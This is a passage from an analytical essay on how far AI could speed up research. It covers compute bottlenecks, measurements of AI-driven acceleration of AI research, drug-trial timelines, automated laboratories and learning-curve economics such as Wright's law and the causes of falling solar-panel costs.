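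Economists' estimates of $\rho$ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, a figure for American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion based on software alone would stop early. On Forethought's reconstruction, that elasticity implies a ceiling of about 6.

Forethought thinks such figures overstate the bottleneck for AI research, for several reasons. Most estimates measure the effects within about a year of a change in a firm's mix of labour and capital. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast-thinking AI could make such adjustments in weeks. The estimates also come from data in which the mix varied about twofold, so they are not evidence about a millionfold change. And they measure the effect of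 adding workers, while AIs doing research would also become smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

Forethought replies that AI researchers need experiments, and that better software lets them run more experiments on each chip. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. There is also good evidence that small experiments have been informative so far. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of experiments near that size that the world could run has fallen over the past decade, but algorithms kept improving. This weakens the objection that only experiments near the largest size are informative and that better algorithms don't make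 those more numerous. The evidence doesn't show how small experiments can get before they mislead.

Forethought's estimate that $\rho$ probably lies between −0.2 and 0 rests partly on a shakier argument. Forethought finds it implausible that the research speed-up has a ceiling below 10, and works backwards from there to $\rho$. That judgement comes from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, so the formula adds little to it. Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise the effective computing power behind AI training 100,000-fold in less than a year.

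The result also depends on which year is used as the starting point, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. Forethought's calculation sets thinking and computing power to 1 today, so its equal weights mean that the two matter equally now. If they instead mattered equally some years ago, and computing power per researcher has grown a hundredfold since then, computing power would now be the more plentiful input. With $\rho$ still at −0.2, unlimited thinking could then speed up progress more than 500 times from today's level, instead of 32 times.

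A better way to estimate the exponent is to use data from AI companies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When researchers become expensive compared with chips, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per researcher, so the size of this response indicates the elasticity. In their basic version, computing power and researchers came out as good substitutes. When they counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models, which had grown enormously, the two came out as complements. The data can't settle which result is right until we know how large an experiment has to be to be informative, and four companies over ten years are a small sample.

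People can be the scarce input too, as long as some research tasks remain that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit for this case. If $L$ now stands for the number of human researchers, AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, and computing power is unlimited, research capacity can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

for an elasticity below 1. Take $\sigma = 0.5$. With half of the tasks automated, the limit is 4 times what the humans could do alone. It is 100 times with 90 percent automated and 10,000 times with 99 percent. The humans all move to the remaining tasks, which is one reason why the limit rises so steeply. It disappears completely when AI can do the last task. The limit from a fixed number of chips doesn't.

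### How many researchers can work at once

Even a company with all the chips it wanted couldn't do a year's research in an afternoon by running more copies of its AI, because some steps have to wait for others. If a project takes 100 days, and 10 of those days go to experiments that each depend on the previous result, an unlimited number of researchers could shorten it to 10 days but no further. More chips would let the company run more experiments at the same time, but the chain gets shorter only if someone makes the experiments in it faster or finds a way to skip one.

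Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and put the results together. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for part of this. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. But the formula still allows any speed if enough researchers join, which can't be right for a team with a given set of tools. A hard limit on useful team size, which better tools raise over time, seems more realistic.

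AI researchers should have a higher limit than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may try the same few ideas.

The long-run pace of research depends on how quickly the limit rises. If tools for coordination and simulation improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the feedback loop works as in the simple formula. If they improve somewhat more slowly, research still accelerates, but more gently. If they improve more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate, which then stays constant. Nobody has measured this well yet, but one could do so by giving teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same research problem and deadline.

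Speeding up one researcher's thinking tenfold avoids the coordination that a team of ten would need, but the researcher still has to wait for experiments.

### Measurements at AI companies

AI has taken over more of the work in AI research than in any other research field, so the effect should show up there first. People who follow the field closely disagree about what to expect. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some see today's use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

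The best measurement so far comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. The main figure comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

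METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The acceleration was greater than many people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't predicted a substantial acceleration, and that one prominent forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

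The factor of two is best treated as a rough estimate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, so the most important finding for this section is one of the hardest to check.

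If overall progress is twice as fast, the thinking must have sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If algorithms supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty in the measurement, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up in algorithmic progress.

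Algorithms in turn come from thinking and experiments. If these matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, speeding up algorithms 2 to 3 times requires speeding up thinking by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

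These figures allow a rough check on the compute bottleneck. If algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast while the supply of experiments grew no faster than before, then with equal weights, thinking must have sped up about 6 times if $\rho$ is 0, 8 times if it is −0.2 and 14 times if it is −0.5. All three are compatible with what the staff report, given how uncertain such reports are. With $\rho$ at −1, which is within the range economists have found elsewhere, the ceiling would be 2, so the acceleration could not have happened. The measurement is therefore evidence against the most severe bottlenecks, but it doesn't distinguish a ceiling of 4 ($\rho$ = −0.5) from no ceiling ($\rho$ = 0). Thinking would have to speed up much more before the difference became easy to see.

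OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Success varied a lot by type of task. The agents managed 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding for inference software, which runs finished models for users.

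Agents' success rates don't measure how much faster researchers work, because researchers decide what to hand over and presumably hold back many tasks that they expect an agent to fail at. The hard tasks also limit how much time researchers save. A researcher might spend half the week checking training runs and half working on inference code. If agents did 79 percent of the first and 25 percent of the second, 48 percent of the work would remain, and the researcher would finish it about twice as fast, ignoring the time it takes to review what the agents did. If agents did all of the checking, the speed-up would rise only to about 2.7 times, so almost all the remaining gain would have to come from the coding.

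### Getting more out of each experiment

Researchers who think better can also get more out of a limited number of experiments by choosing them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability in AI models with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments one at a time on a single Nvidia H100 chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two of whom attempted each problem under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

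If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. For these problems, replacing the best expert with Opus 5.5 was as good as making the chip 2.3 times as fast. This supports Forethought's reply that the number of chips doesn't determine the amount of useful experimentation. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

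The quality of the final results rose much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Models began reaching an expert's score sooner, but their results at the end of the 40 hours kept improving at the same pace as before. The three-month doubling therefore matters less for technology, where people often care more about whether a problem gets solved at all than about how little chip time it took.

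The problems were also unusually tidy, in that every experiment got a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models coped by building their own tests. They were also worse than the best experts at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment.

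Two other results from *TasteVal* bear on how far thinking can replace experiments. In the first, *TasteVal* had Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer while experiments ran. The model became 1.38 times as efficient for 53 percent more money, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is wide enough that there may have been no gain. In the second, models had to predict an experiment's score before seeing it, since someone who can predict a result needn't run the experiment. Some of the variation between runs is random, so no model could predict it. Current models removed about half of the remaining error, compared with guessing that the last score would repeat. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will remove 90 percent of it by around October 2030. Even at that pace, AI researchers would still run plenty of experiments for some years.

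Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for originality. Most combined or adjusted known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the human experts' solutions did either, so the lack of new components probably reflects the limits of one chip and 40 hours more than a weakness specific to AI.

Research taste also includes choosing good problems, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from literature up to 2025 with what scientists published in 2026. The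 models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than the experts could score badly. That seems an unlikely explanation for the scores of today's models, but it would make such tests useless for evaluating a superintelligence.

### Why industry may respond differently

The companies in these studies do research under very favourable conditions. Their experiments run on computers, which AI can operate without physical labour. Scoring a result in *TasteVal* typically took less than ten minutes. An improved algorithm also works on every chip the company already owns, whereas a better turbine blade doesn't improve turbines that are already running. METR measured how fast models improved on tests, which is very different from how fast goods such as steel become cheaper.

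Forethought's case for a mild bottleneck depends on AI researchers being able to try an idea on a small model, stop an unpromising run early and optimise every layer of their software. It points out that a washing machine factory has much less to gain from optimising every part of its process and no clear equivalent of a smaller experiment, which it uses to explain why figures from manufacturing are too pessimistic for AI research. By the same reasoning, manufacturing forecasts based on figures from AI research are too optimistic.

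The earlier table indicates how much this matters. Suppose research now raises an economy's productivity by 1 percent a year, thinking and equipment have equal weights, and the amount of equipment is fixed. Ten times as much thinking would raise productivity growth to between 2.3 and 3.2 percent for any $\rho$ from −0.5 to 0. Unlimited thinking would raise it to 4 percent if $\rho$ is −0.5 and to 32 percent if $\rho$ is −0.2, though ideas would soon get harder to find at that pace. A modest speed-up from thinking alone is therefore a fairly safe prediction for industry, but a huge one requires $\rho$ to be near zero, which the evidence from AI companies doesn't establish even for software.

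Industrial research could speed up more than this in two ways. Software research might produce much better simulators, which would move part of industrial research onto computers and give it some of the advantages of software research. Machines could also build more laboratories and test rigs, so the amount of equipment would no longer be fixed. Neither would do much to shorten a test that has to wait for the outcome it measures, such as how a patient is doing two years after treatment.

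## Experiments and trials that take a fixed time

Medicine relies heavily on tests whose outcomes take time to appear, yet some of the boldest forecasts about AI concern medicine. The best known dates from October 2024, when Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. The 5 to 10 years start when what he calls powerful AI arrives, meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

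### Amodei's compressed century

Economists study how much one more worker adds to output, which is sometimes very little. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains almost nothing from another pilot. Amodei, who did research in biology before he worked on AI, proposes asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence and lists five things that can keep it low. Cells, animals and hardware can only work so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many theories. Some systems are too chaotic or complicated to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people can do, as do the laws of physics.

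He still expects a tenfold speed-up, because he thinks a few discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

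The CRISPR example is weaker than it sounds because part of the delay came from waiting for the DNA data and experiments described earlier. Researchers who make one discovery also tend to get better laboratories, so repeated success isn't purely a sign of talent. Amodei's argument makes a large speed-up in finding new methods plausible, but he admits that the factor of ten is a guess.

He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because each experiment takes a certain time and researchers have to learn from one before they can design the next. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both views can be true if the longest chain of experiments takes several years, because more laboratories could run more chains at once but couldn't shorten any of them.

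Amodei has since repeated the forecast with almost the same dates but in stronger terms. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) kept the same definition of powerful AI. In September he said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (TechSpot 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*). The 2024 essay pictured these changes between about 2031 and 2036 if powerful AI came early, but it allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that doctors might be unable to reverse existing damage from Alzheimer's. The German politician Karl Lauterbach and several doctors called the new timeline impossible (Constantin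 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Experts cited by TechSpot gave the length of trials as the reason.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not bring a century of progress across technology as a whole in under ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper and the chips for running models supply about 2.5 times as much computing power.

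They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise 600-fold. A rough check gives a similar number. Research effort has to grow to keep progress steady, because ideas get harder to find. At 4 percent a year, it would grow about 50-fold over a century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes ten times as much effort again, or about 500-fold in all. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which is far more than the calculation requires.

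MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that experiments, laboratory equipment and drug trials would slow progress, and they allow for this by raising the required increase from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That allowance looks too small, because they assume that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. In the CES formula from the previous section, with equal weights and a fixed amount of equipment, a 600-fold rise in research input requires 360,000 times as much thinking if $\rho$ is 0. If $\rho$ is −0.2, research input can't rise more than 32-fold, however much thinking is added. The forecast therefore holds only if bottlenecks are very mild or there are many more laboratories.

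MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more laboratories, where people, and later robots, do the physical work under AI direction. They also expect AI to spend the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on designing the most useful experiments. And they point out that the overall pace is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine made none. But a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't give Patel the products of 2050, and they too expect drug development to speed up less than fields that need no slow experiments.

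### Faster drugs and more drugs

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for design and seven for trials, and AI makes the design work $s$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{10}{3/s + 7}$$

With $s = 10$ the overall speed-up is 1.37, and with instant design it is 1.43. Real figures give a similar result. According to OpenAI, clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years and the full path from research to approval takes 12 to 15, so eliminating everything before the trials would make the path 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the trials to about a year.

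Trial length also limits how often researchers can learn from their mistakes. A decade has room for only one seven-year trial, so researchers couldn't use its results to design a better drug and test it in the same decade. If trials took a year, they could make nearly ten attempts in a row.

The number of new drugs can grow much more than this, because trials of different drugs run side by side and most of them now fail. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group. Phase II gives a first indication of whether the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The trade group BIO found that between 2011 and 2020, 52 percent of drugs moved on from Phase I, 29 percent from Phase II and 58 percent from Phase III. Regulators then approved 91 percent of those that reached them. The chance that a drug entering Phase I reaches patients is therefore

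$$0.520 \times 0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.079$$

or 7.9 percent, the figure OpenAI also gives. Now suppose that better design raised the success rate to 90 percent in each phase. With one trial per phase and the same total of 167 trials, the outcome would be:

| Success rates | Phase I trials | Phase II trials | Phase III trials | Drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2011–2020 | 100 | 52 | 15 | 8 |
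| 90 percent in each phase | 62 | 55 | 50 | 41 |

The same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, though none would arrive sooner. But the number of Phase III trials, which are the largest and most expensive, would more than triple. If hospitals could run only 15 Phase III trials, the number of new drugs would less than double, because about half of the drugs that enter Phase III already reach patients. Better candidates would therefore help much more if the capacity for large trials grew too.

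A success rate of 90 percent may be realistic for Phase I, but Phase II is far from it. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes among the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, but only 4 among the 10 that had completed Phase II. Chemists can learn a lot about safety from earlier molecules, but whether a drug helps patients depends on what causes their disease, which is often unknown. Knowing more about causes helps. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics supported the link between their target and the disease. Much of the knowledge about causes could come from existing data.

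More effective drugs could also make trials smaller. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients differ from each other. A weak drug with $d = 0.2$ needs 400 patients per group, while one four times as effective needs 25. That saves a lot of recruiting. But it doesn't make a slow disease show its outcome sooner, and small trials miss rare harms. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one person in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people.

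In a later interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that trials of better-designed drugs would take perhaps one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this view common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the most important barrier. OpenAI's figures give her some support. The average length of clinical trials rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018, even though biologists learned a great deal over that time. But few drugs from that period worked as well as the ones Amodei has in mind, so the figures don't refute him.

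### A vaccine and a lung drug

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how quickly a trial can go when a drug works very well and everyone is in a hurry. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days later. They could do this because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and ways to deliver mRNA into cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design:

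| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Final design to first injection | 63 |
| First injection to start of the large trial | 133 |
| Start of the large trial to first results | 112 |
| First results to authorisation | 32 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. In the large trial, 30,000 people received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then waited for some of them to catch COVID-19. By the time of the first results, 95 people had caught it, 90 of them in the placebo group. Better reasoning couldn't have made people catch the virus sooner, but enrolling twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved the wait for infections.

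Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months instead of nine. The two injections and the time for protection to build up alone take six weeks. To meet his schedule, regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels, or on a trial that deliberately infected volunteers.

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a more typical case. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company reports that it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to find a candidate drug, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

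In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams of the drug once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The effect is still very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95 percent intervals of 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo, and lists liver toxicity among the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

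Insilico's Phase III trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that the first patient had received a dose on 9 September and that the lead investigator expected approval in three to four years if things went well. Since Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021, approval would come about nine years after the design was finished. If those nine years are held fixed, the company's own figures for the design stage imply that AI made the whole path only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. But each patient's treatment takes only one of the remaining three to four years. The rest goes to recruiting patients, analysing results and getting approval, which more hospitals and quicker administration could shorten without any change in how the disease progresses.

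These lags also make it hard to judge AI by the drugs now reaching patients. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* notes that a cancer vaccine often credited to AI on social media entered Phase I in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. By the same reasoning, it will mostly be the 2030s before we know how well drugs that AI designs in 2026 work.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can run many more experiments at once. In early 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to its automated laboratory to look for a cheaper way of making proteins in a cell extract. The model proposed recipes, robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent compared with the previous best. But the result covers one protein in one kind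 of extract, and people still had to prepare materials.

The laboratory tested an average of 6,000 recipes per round, but it had to finish each round before starting the next. Ten times as many robots would have tested 60,000 recipes per round in about the same time. That helps much more when searching a large set of possible recipes than when each step depends on the last.

In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University reported that its automated system for making quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, collected at least ten times as much data as earlier systems in the same time. The system sends chemicals through a narrow channel, changing the mixture continuously and measuring it every half second. Earlier systems waited up to an hour for a reaction to settle and then measured it once.

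More results are useful only if someone interprets them correctly. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab hadn't made any new materials. In many cases the software had misidentified a known compound with randomly arranged atoms as a new one with an orderly arrangement. Better AI should make fewer such mistakes, so this is more an objection to the early system than to automated laboratories in general.

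Some people think Amodei underestimates how much machines could speed up experiments. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected experiments to run at least ten times as fast with humanlike robots as when AI has to work through people. Another doubted that anyone could be confident a given bottleneck is unavoidable, since AI could put more thought into it than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. A tenfold speedup is plausible where people's working hours set the pace, but robots can't shorten the time an experiment spends waiting for cells to divide.

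Part of a laboratory project's time goes to work other than experiments. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that both institutes use AI agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch a project into years. AI could shorten these stages without new equipment.

### Which delays could shrink

Nature sets some delays, while others come from a shortage of equipment or from rules. They respond to different remedies:

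| Delay | Source | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Cells have to grow | Nature | Faster-growing organisms, cell-free reactions, simulation |
| A disease has to run its course | Nature | Surrogate measures; more patients if the trial is waiting for rare events |
| People have to age | Nature | Surrogate measures |
| Researchers wait for instruments, trial sites or patients | Equipment and staff | More laboratories and hospitals, trials run in parallel |
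| Regulators and ethics boards have to give permission | Rules | Faster reviews, overlapping trial phases |

Even a delay set by nature can depend on the method. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which take about 7 hours for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and about 20 days for typical human cells. Ginkgo's experiment avoided growing cells between rounds by using a cell extract. But bacteria and extracts can't replace human tissue in every experiment. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei that deals only with cells, argues that his forecast would require much faster experiments and better data.

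Simulation can replace an experiment once researchers have shown that it predicts the result reliably. The FDA already accepts simulations in place of some trials that measure how one drug changes the blood level of another. Simulating whether a drug will slow Alzheimer's is much harder, because nobody fully understands what causes the disease.

Rules can cause short but wasteful delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the FDA held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its Phase III results, possibly because the agency has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. But review is now a small part of the total time. According to OpenAI, the FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Rules also affect how long it takes to set up and run a trial, and much larger savings may be possible there. In March 2020, British researchers went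 from a draft plan for their RECOVERY trial to the first patient in nine days. Three months later they had shown, with more than 6,000 patients, that a cheap steroid saved lives in severe COVID-19. They finished so quickly partly because the trial measured deaths within 28 days.

Trials for slower diseases need a surrogate measure, something that changes early and reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. The amount of HIV in the blood does this well enough that regulators could judge new HIV drugs after 24 weeks instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to be a poor surrogate. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them until a trial in the late 1980s found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

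Trials of drugs for ageing need a surrogate most of all, because the outcome takes decades. Amodei suggests that the most important missing tool may be a measure of ageing that a drug can improve only by slowing ageing. A superintelligence could look for one in stored blood samples from long-running studies, because researchers know how long many of the donors lived. But such data show only which measures correlate with a long life. To find out whether changing a measure lengthens life, researchers have to change it and wait, which takes two to three years in mice and much longer in people.

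## Learning by producing

After a new drug or material passes its tests, someone has to manufacture it at a price people will pay. The first units are usually expensive, and later ones get cheaper as the makers find out what goes wrong. Economists call the improvements in cost or quality that come from production "learning by doing". As Erdil told Patel, scaling up also leads to discoveries.

### Wright's law

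In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published figures on how the cost of an aeroplane depended on the number already built. As Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Wright found that the labour needed for the $N$th airframe falls in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$. The general version is now known as Wright's law:

$$c(N) = c_1 N^{-b}$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $N$ is cumulative production, or the number of units made so far, and $b$ measures how strongly cost responds. Every doubling of $N$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, so it equals $1 - 2^{-b}$. With Wright's exponent of 1/3 it is about 21 percent. If the 100th airframe takes 10,000 hours of labour, the 200th takes about 7,900 and the 400th about 6,300. (Wright's original hypothesis was about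 the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, but after the first few dozen planes the average falls at nearly the same rate.)

Solar modules, the panels that people mount on roofs, have had a learning rate of about 20 percent since the 1970s, as Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) note in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. To see what such a rate implies, suppose a new product has to become ten times cheaper before most people can afford it. The number of doublings, $n$, follows from

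$$0.8^n = 0.1, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.8} \approx 10.3$$

Cumulative production therefore has to rise almost 1,300-fold. The tenfold fall in cost takes 21 years if cumulative production doubles every two years, and 5 years if it doubles every six months.

Thinking harder doesn't increase $N$. If an AI only designed products while factories expanded at their usual pace, the wait would still be 21 years, but an automated economy that expanded production four times as fast would cut it to 5. Learning curves therefore limit thought without production much more than they limit an economy whose production grows fast. How fast production could grow depends on how quickly machines can build more machines.

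New products also have an advantage because their doublings start from a small base. A manufacturer that has made 1,000 units needs to make about 1.3 million for the tenfold fall in cost, and one large factory may be enough for that. If the world has already made a billion units of a product, the same fall would take more than a trillion. Most future technologies would start from a small base.

All of this assumes that cost depends on how much people have produced, no matter how quickly. Economists have argued about that assumption for decades.

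### Arrow's version

In the 1950s economists knew that machines alone couldn't explain the growth of the previous two centuries, and they treated technological progress as something that simply happened as time passed. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1962 that relying on such a trend was "basically a confession of ignorance". In his theory, progress depended on experience instead. One of his examples was the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by almost 2 percent a year for 15 years although the owners made no new investment.

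From psychologists' work on learning, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems and that repeating old ones soon teaches them little. He therefore measured experience by $G$, the total of all capital goods that the economy has ever produced, since every new machine confronts its builders and users with new problems. The labour needed to run a newly built machine is then

$$\ell = k\,G^{-n}$$

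where $k$ and $n$ are constants. This has the same form as Wright's law, but the learning happens across the whole economy, and firms that had no part in building the earlier machines benefit as well.

If people learn from new problems, as Arrow thought, the number of units produced is only a stand-in for the number of problems encountered. A superintelligence that foresaw half of the problems would need to produce fewer units to find the rest. Wright's law doesn't rule this out, because the data behind it come from factories run by people.

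### What made solar panels cheap

Besiroglu says that nobody had a sketch of today's solar panel design twenty years ago, before manufacturers had learned from building earlier panels. Researchers have studied solar panels closely enough to test this claim. According to Euronews (2025), panel prices have fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1970s.

Kavlak and colleagues split up the part of this fall that happened between 1980 and 2012, when the cost of a module dropped from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars. They wrote an equation that calculates the cost from engineering quantities such as the thickness of the silicon and the size of the factory. They then worked out how much each quantity had contributed and classified its cause:

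| What changed | 1980 | 2012 | Share of cost fall | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Cost of materials other than silicon | – | – | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 16% | Mostly the chip industry |
| Silicon used per area of wafer | 0.25 cm | 0.04 cm | 14% | Research |
| Area of each wafer | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | Research |
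| Yearly output of a typical factory | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 11% | Scale |
| Share of output without faults | 75% | 95% | 7% | Learning by doing |

(The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one remaining item, the basic level of factory costs, rose slightly.) In total, research accounts for 59 percent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for only 7 percent.

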